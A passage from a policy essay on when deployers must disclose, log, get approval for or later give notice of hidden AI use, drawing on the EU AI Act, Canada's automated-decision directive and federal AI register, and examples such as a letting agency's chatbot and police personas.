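If the tip had carried a reliable identifier, the police could have traced it to Anthropic without waiting for the company to search its logs. The simplest identifier is the line of text that a browser sends to every website, which names its software. Anyone can change that line, so it can't be relied on to identify a sender who wants to hide.

Signed web requests are harder to fake. The agent's provider creates two linked keys, keeps one secret and publishes the other at its own web address. When the agent contacts a site, its software uses the secret key to sign parts of the request, such as the site's address and the time the signature expires. The site checks the signature against the published key. An impostor without the secret key fails this check, and someone who copies a signature can use it only until it expires. OpenAI signs its ChatGPT agent's requests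 this way.

The signature proves to the website that the sender holds the provider's secret key. It doesn't prove who instructed the agent, whether that person approved a purchase, or whether anything in the request, such as a murder tip, is true. The site can't infer much from a missing signature either, because neither ordinary human visitors nor disguised agents sign their requests.

The Commission mentions another kind of identifier that could support its second disclosure. The EU's Digital Identity Wallets, and similar wallets proposed for businesses, can hold electronic statements that verify an agent's identity, attributes and authority. A letting agency's agent could use one to prove that it was acting for the agency. The recipient would need software to read the statement and a reason to trust whoever issued it.

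| Identifier | What it establishes | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Browser name sent with a request | Only what the sender claims to be | Nobody, from the name alone |
| Signed web request | Someone with the provider's secret key sent it | The receiving website |
| Signed email | A particular domain's mail system vouches for it | The recipient's mail service |
| Statement in a digital wallet | The issuer vouches for the agent's identity or authority | Software that accepts the wallet |
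| Visible line saying an AI wrote the message | Only what the sender claims | Nobody, from the line alone, though anyone can read it |

The first four can all work without anyone seeing them. Many companies already sign their email, and a message from Claire would carry the same signature as one from a human colleague. The previous landlord's mail service could confirm that the agency had sent it, but he still wouldn't know that a machine had written it. A signed web request doesn't help the waiter on the telephone. The Commission therefore doesn't accept machine-readable marks as a notice under Article 50(1) if people can't perceive them.

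A website could turn the signature into a notice by showing its staff a label such as "sent by an AI agent". This works only if the agent signs its requests and the site displays the label. If 60% of agents signed and half of sites displayed the label, and the two were independent, only 30% of the agents' messages would arrive with one. A site might also use the signature only to block agents or charge them more, without telling its staff.

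A visible line has the opposite weakness, because a fraudster can write "I am an AI assistant acting for City Lettings" as easily as the agency can. The email would serve the previous landlord best if it opened with that sentence and carried a signature that his mail service had matched to the agency's domain. Neither would show whether his former tenant had agreed to the enquiry, but he could then phone the agency to ask.

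## Should hidden AI action need stricter approval, records or later notice?

An AI agent that emails a stranger can disclose in its first line that it is an AI. Some deployers leave this out because nobody thought of it or because it would lose them business. Others, such as police investigating a fraud, have a good reason to leave it out. A law could require deployers who don't disclose an AI to get permission beforehand, keep fuller records or notify people afterwards. Requiring permission is most worthwhile when a deployer deliberately conceals an AI that could do serious harm. When nobody has mentioned the AI, the deployer can usually mention it, and the extra duties are useful mainly as a reason to do so.

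### Proposals that come close

Published proposals tend to cover only part of this question. The AI Act comes close with its category for transparency risks, which the European Commission says addresses dangers including impersonation, manipulation at scale and fraud. But outside police work, the Act doesn't allow a chatbot's provider to get permission for not telling people they are dealing with an AI in exchange for keeping better records and notifying them later.

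Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, propose that regulators use a system's "error profile", meaning the kinds of mistakes it makes and whom they affect, to decide when to impose stricter duties. They argue that organisations often excuse secrecy by claiming that people would cheat the system or competitors would copy it, and that these claims can hide poor or self-serving design. Under their proposal, a bank whose program wrongly refused 12% of reliable borrowers but wrongly accepted only 1% of unreliable ones would have to justify that imbalance or disclose more about the program.

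The proposal concerns secrecy about how a system works, not whether people know it exists. It also uses a system's errors to decide on disclosure, whereas a hiddenness criterion would require a search for errors when a system's use is undisclosed. The two could work together, because that search would produce the error profile the proposal needs. Calculating the profile can be difficult. For example, a bank can't learn whether the people it refused would have repaid unless it lends to a few of them at random.

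Tools for rating AI agents' actions can also overlook what the affected person knows. *AURA-Eval* (2026) rates an action on factors such as severity, how many people or files it affects, and whether anyone can undo it. It also considers whether someone can stop the action before it takes effect, and counts a mandatory confirmation dialog as full oversight. But that dialog normally appears to the person using the agent. If a tenant approves the agent's email to her old landlord, the action scores well on oversight, although the landlord had no chance to stop it.

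### Canada's rival design

Canada's federal government bases how much notice people should get on how much a decision could affect them. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorts systems into four levels, from Level I, for decisions with brief and reversible effects, to Level IV, for decisions with very large and irreversible effects. It covers software that only assists an official as well as software that decides alone.

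Under the 2023 version, a Level I system needs no notice. From Level II up, departments must post a plain-language notice wherever clients use the service: online, in person, by post or by telephone. From Level III up, a human must make the final decision, and the deputy head, a department's most senior official, must approve the system. Level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Experts must also review any system above Level I, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, though these experts can be government employees or contractors.

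Keeping its software secret doesn't move a department up a level. If two departments use the same Level II program and only one posts a notice, the other has broken the rules. Requiring notice is simpler than licensing secrecy, and it leaves departments less room to bargain. Where a government can require openness for every important decision, a separate test for whether the AI is hidden adds little.

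The directive's main weakness is that it applies least to the secret systems for which a hiddenness test would be most useful. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes the armed forces, the Canada Revenue Agency and national security systems, although it encourages departments to apply as much of the directive to security systems as they safely can. It also excludes chatbots that only direct people to government websites. The directive doesn't cover private companies.

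Departments also score their own systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that scores at least 80% on safeguards can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a benefits program that scored 90 for risk, or 53% of the maximum, would be at Level III. The deduction would lower its score to 76.5, or 45%, which would move it to Level II and remove the requirement under the 2023 rules that a human make the final decision.

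A department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option, so a badly understood system can look safer than a well-understood one. The listed risk areas include privacy, autonomy and whether a decision is reversible, but not whether clients know about the system. Button's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, from a company that helps departments complete these assessments, acknowledges that nobody independently verifies the levels or enforces the directive.

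The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (November 2024) proposed that departments give notice and name an approving official at every level. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the software. Notice at Level I would take little effort and would help when a department had underestimated a system's effects, because clients would at least know what to complain about.

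### Who should approve concealment, and on what grounds?

British surveillance law requires a more senior or more independent approver for more intrusive surveillance. A similar rule for AI could let a named manager approve minor concealment, such as a shop testing for a week whether customers notice that a chatbot writes its delivery updates. If the AI could cause someone to lose their home, job or liberty, the approver should come from outside the organisation.

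Requiring a manager's approval has some value even if no outsider has to approve the decision too. If a manager at the letting agency had to sign a form explaining why the agency shouldn't tell applicants about its social media screening, she might find she had no reason to give. The form would also record who made the decision and when, in case anyone investigated it later.

Having to sign a form won't stop a manager who wants the system. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to AI agents, warns that a deployer could choose a measure of loss or a safety margin that favours approval. It recommends declaring the measure and the decision rule before anyone sees the results. For example, the agency could commit in advance to stopping the screening if more than 3% of a checked sample had been matched with the wrong person's posts. If the check then found 5%, the manager couldn't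 claim that the limit had been 6%.

An outside approver should first ask whether telling people would defeat a legitimate purpose. The approver should then ask Luban's question, whether the people who would frustrate the plan if they knew have good grounds for doing so. Applicants who would ask for a human instead of Claire have good grounds, so the fact that they would object if they knew would count against the agency. The deployer should also have to say how many bystanders the AI will affect, when the concealment will end, and why a more open method wouldn't work.

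The cost of outside approval is harder on small deployers. If approval costs £3,000 a year, an agency with 10,000 applicants pays 30p for each, while a landlord with 40 pays £75. But either can avoid the fee by telling applicants about the software, which costs almost nothing. The burden falls on small organisations that need secrecy, such as a shop that wants to use a hidden AI camera to catch an employee who is stealing. A regulator could charge them less without lowering the standard for approval.

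If deployers can avoid stricter rules by disclosing their use of AI, some may make only a token disclosure, such as adding "we may use AI" to their terms and conditions. To prevent this, regulators could accept a standard sentence at the top of a message or beside the "submit" button, and count any other notice as disclosure only if the deployer can show that people noticed and understood it. An inspector could check this by asking 50 recent applicants what happened to their forms after they sent them, rather than whether they saw a notice, because some people remember notices that were never there.

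Even a good notice should remove only the duties that arise from hiding the AI. If disclosure also removed the ordinary duties to check for errors and discrimination, a deployer could avoid those checks by adding a one-sentence notice.

### What must a log contain?

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep the logs they control, generally for at least six months. Legislators also postponed these duties until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act.

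Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but for most systems it doesn't specify each item to record. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) applies this requirement to companies that use language models in hiring. It says they should decide how detailed the log will be, find out which events it misses, and consider whether it will record the part played by an outside company's model and whether to add an alert for attempted tampering. These steps would help an engineer or an inspector find out what the software did.

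If a log has to make up for the lack of complaints, it should also contain what the affected person would have contributed.

| What a complainant could supply | What the log needs instead |
|---|---|
| Her name and address | A secure way to identify and contact each affected person |
| "That eviction wasn't mine" | Each fact the software relied on, and its source |
| "The clerk wouldn't listen" | What the employee saw, and whether she changed the result |
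| "Nobody told me" | What notice the person got, and when |
| "My friend had the same income and got the flat" | Results for comparable people |

Even this log can't reveal every mistake. If the program confused an applicant with an evicted tenant of the same name, the log will record an eviction and the database that supplied it. An auditor who reads only the log will see nothing wrong, so auditors should also regularly telephone some of the applicants, who will then learn about the screening. In the earlier error calculation, an audit of a hidden system caught as many errors as complaints about an open one only when the audit covered 10% of cases.

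Agents make it harder to reconstruct what happened. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that existing audit models assume one application and one transaction, but several agents in different organisations may share a task. Investigators then have to combine separate logs, timestamped by different clocks, to find out who authorised an action, on what basis and for what purpose. For example, the agency's agent might ask another company's agent to phone a previous landlord. If the two logs don't share a reference number, an investigator may find a request at 10:02 and a call at 10:05 but be unable to prove that the request led to the call.

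Six months may also be too short a time to keep a log. If an applicant is refused a flat in January and finds out about the screening in August, the agency may already have deleted the log. Colorado's three-year rule for compliance records avoids much of this problem. A hidden system's log should be kept until the affected person has had time to act on a notice, even if someone has approved delaying the notice.

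### Who may read it?

A detailed log can do some of the same harm as the hidden system. *agent-risk* notes that records of an agent's steps can contain user data. If the agency screens 10,000 applicants a year and reads posts by five different friends of each, a complete log covers 60,000 people. The friends would probably rather the agency deleted their posts than kept them in case of an audit.

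The agency could keep the web address of each post and the program's conclusion, but not the text. That protects the friends better, but if someone later deletes the post, nobody can check the conclusion. *agent-risk* sets out conditions under which logs trimmed for privacy still support parts of its risk calculation, which a deployer can check before relying on the logs. The best compromise for the letting agency may be to keep the text only for cases chosen at random for audit as applications arrive, and only until the audit is over.

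Affected people should be able to read their own entries in the log, except for details about others. Auditors need to see individual cases, but the agency's lettings staff don't, and they might be tempted to look up a neighbour, so the log should also record who has opened it.

### Telling a regulator instead

When a deployer can't safely tell someone that an AI is acting on them, it can sometimes tell a regulator instead. Cofone and Strandburg argue that people subject to a decision, the public and competitors use information differently, so a disclosure doesn't have to reach all of them. They think organisations can reveal error rates without helping people to cheat or exposing trade secrets. A regulator could start with the error rates and demand details only if something looked wrong.

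They also define "gaming" a system more narrowly than companies often do, as using a strategy to win a benefit one shouldn't have. A customer who tells her bank she is travelling, so that its fraud software won't block her card, is only preventing a mistake. A bank that keeps its rules secret may therefore be protecting itself from honest customers as well as fraudsters.

Reports to regulators also suit effects too diffuse for individual notices to cover. The property website whose software hid an advert from 8,000 visitors can't sensibly write to each of them about a flat they never saw, but it could report how often different groups saw housing adverts. *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, a 2026 consultation by Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly suggests that researchers and civil society groups may need aggregate data, while a worker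 needs to know how to contest an assessment.

But a regulator with few staff may not read the reports. Colorado budgeted for less than half of one employee's time for its whole law on automated decisions. Deployers should therefore report a few standard figures that a small office can compare automatically. An applicant still won't learn from these reports that her own record is wrong, so reporting to the regulator should replace individual notice only where notice is impossible or harmful.

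### How complete are public registers?

Governments can also publish a list of the AI systems they use. Canada released its first federal AI register in November 2025, and the minister responsible called it an important step in building public trust (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that the Netherlands, Britain, Norway, France and the United States also have registers or inventories.

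*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries in the Canadian register. They came from 42 organisations, although the federal government has more than 200. A reader can't tell whether a missing organisation has no AI or hasn't reported it, and since the register was a first version, an absence doesn't prove concealment. Of the systems listed, 24.4% had no information about their data practices.

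An earlier Canadian register was much smaller. In 2024, CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* reported that the government had published only 18 impact assessments, while researcher Joanna Redden had found hundreds of uses of AI. The government replied that many of those uses had no direct effect on individuals or businesses. Some plainly didn't, such as software that detects marine mammals in aerial photographs. But Redden had taken two years to compile the list, so few people could have checked the government's explanation.

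The new register covers some systems that the directive doesn't. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt from the directive, but its software for detecting fraudulent transactions is in the register. So is a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system listed. A traveller could learn from the register that the tool exists, but not whether it had flagged her or how to correct a mistake, which Das and colleagues call "visibility without contestability".

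Scassa reports that the register also records whether a system's users are told about it. That field could mislead people, because Das and colleagues found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The users of many of these systems are officials, who already know about the software they use. A better field would record whether and when the people the system assesses are told about it.

Secret systems are the hardest to include in a public register. Scassa accepts that disclosing some cybersecurity and national security tools could harm the public, but thinks that openness about facial recognition and predictive policing is clearly in the public interest. The Dutch register has 13 police entries, including both kinds of system. Where even a general description would be dangerous, a government could publish the number of hidden systems it has approved and how many people they affected,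 as American courts do with statistics on wiretaps. Canada consulted the public on its register between January and March 2026, and promised in its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment* to report on the responses in the autumn.

### When should later notice arrive?

The deadline for notifying someone should run from when the system finishes with that person. If it ran from the end of the operation, an agency could leave its screening program on for years and never have to notify anyone. Thirty days, the period Colorado allows after a refusal, seems reasonable for most decisions, but someone competing for a flat or a job needs to hear within days.

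The usual reason for delaying notice is that it would tip off a wrongdoer. British law can make it a crime for bank staff to tell a customer that the bank has reported her for suspected money laundering. But a deployer can often keep its reasons secret without hiding the action. Suppose a bank blocks 1,000 payments and 900 turn out to be innocent. The 100 fraudsters will see that their payments have failed whatever the bank says, so they learn very little if it tells all 1,000 customers that software blocked the payment and how to reach a person. The other 900 can then get the mistake fixed.

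Longer delays in notice should need a specific reason, such as a danger to an investigation or to someone's safety. Embarrassment and lost sales shouldn't qualify, because a deployer could cite them in nearly every case. Someone other than the deployer should decide, as a judge does for American wiretaps, and the delay should expire on a fixed date unless that person renews it. A bank can't ask a judge about every suspicious payment, so a regulator could approve short delays for a whole class of cases and review the long ones individually.

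Sending too many notices would defeat their purpose. A customer who makes 600 card payments a year doesn't want 600 messages saying that software checked a payment for fraud. The bank could explain the checks when she opens the account and write to her again only when a check affects her. If the checks stop 0.5% of her payments, she gets three messages a year and has a reason to read each of them.

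### Five tests

The table below combines these duties according to how hidden an AI is and how much harm it could do. It is an illustration and doesn't come from any law or published proposal. "Open" means the person knows about the AI early enough to act on that knowledge.

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | No extra duties | Ordinary duties for important systems, such as checks for errors and a human review |
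| **Unmentioned** | General notice | Disclose. Otherwise, detailed log, outside audit and individual notice within 30 days |
| **Concealed** | A named manager approves in writing and sets an end date; individual notice afterwards | An independent body approves in advance; detailed log, outside audit, and individual notice unless that body delays it |

A *spam filter* is usually unmentioned and is low-stakes for most messages, so a line in the email service's help pages is enough. Canada's directive also leaves spam filters out. But if the agency's filter sends an applicant's enquiry to the junk folder, the agency can't notify her about a message it never noticed. It would help her more by checking that folder once a day than by carrying out any of the duties in the table.

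*Bank fraud detection* belongs mostly in the open, high-stakes cell, because banks can tell customers about the checks while keeping the exact rules secret. The table would be too strict if it treated every secret rule as a concealed system. It might also be too lenient, since a bank could describe its checks openly and still block far more honest payments by recent immigrants than by other customers. The regulator would need the bank's error rates to notice this. The Canadian government's directive covers fraud scoring when a department uses it to help make an administrative decision, so a whole field doesn't have to be exempt just because disclosure might tip people off.

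The *letting agency*'s systems fall in different cells of the table. The agency conceals that Claire is an AI, and an independent body should refuse permission for this because the agency has no better reason than the one already rejected. The social media screening is unmentioned and high-stakes. If the agency kept quiet about it, it would have to pay for audits and then write to all 10,000 applicants within 30 days. After the first few hundred letters, the screening would be common knowledge in the city. Later notice is therefore little more than slow disclosure when an organisation repeats a practice every day, and the agency would do better to mention the screening on the application form. The table doesn't settle whether the agency should screen people's posts at all.

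A *police persona* is concealed and high-stakes, so an independent body would have to approve it, whereas a superintendent's approval might be enough under British law. The body could approve a persona that befriends people suspected of trafficking children, but probably not one that joins lawful protesters to learn their plans, because the police would struggle to name a crime.

Later notice is harder. If 50 personas each talk to 20 people and the police charge 30 of them, the other 970 have also chatted with a program or confided in it. The police could retire a persona before notifying the people it talked to, but a suspect's friend might pass the notice on while the investigation continues, so the independent body may have to allow long delays. For someone who exchanged only a few words with the persona, deleting the conversation without using it may be kinder than sending a letter from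 the police.

An *agent that emails strangers* fits the table worst, because its emails can fall into different cells on the same day. It might ask one landlord whether a flat is free and another whether his former tenant paid the rent. If it says it is an AI each time, both emails are open, but only the second needs much further care. A provider could have the agent ask its user for approval before it requests information about another person. But users would then be approving their own requests, and someone trying to find a former partner would readily do so.

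A private user is unlikely to keep a proper log, so the provider would have to do it, and would then hold a lot of other people's correspondence. But the log would contain every recipient's address. If the provider discovered that its agent had left out the introduction in 200 emails, it could write to all 200 people the same day, though each would then have two unrequested messages to deal with.
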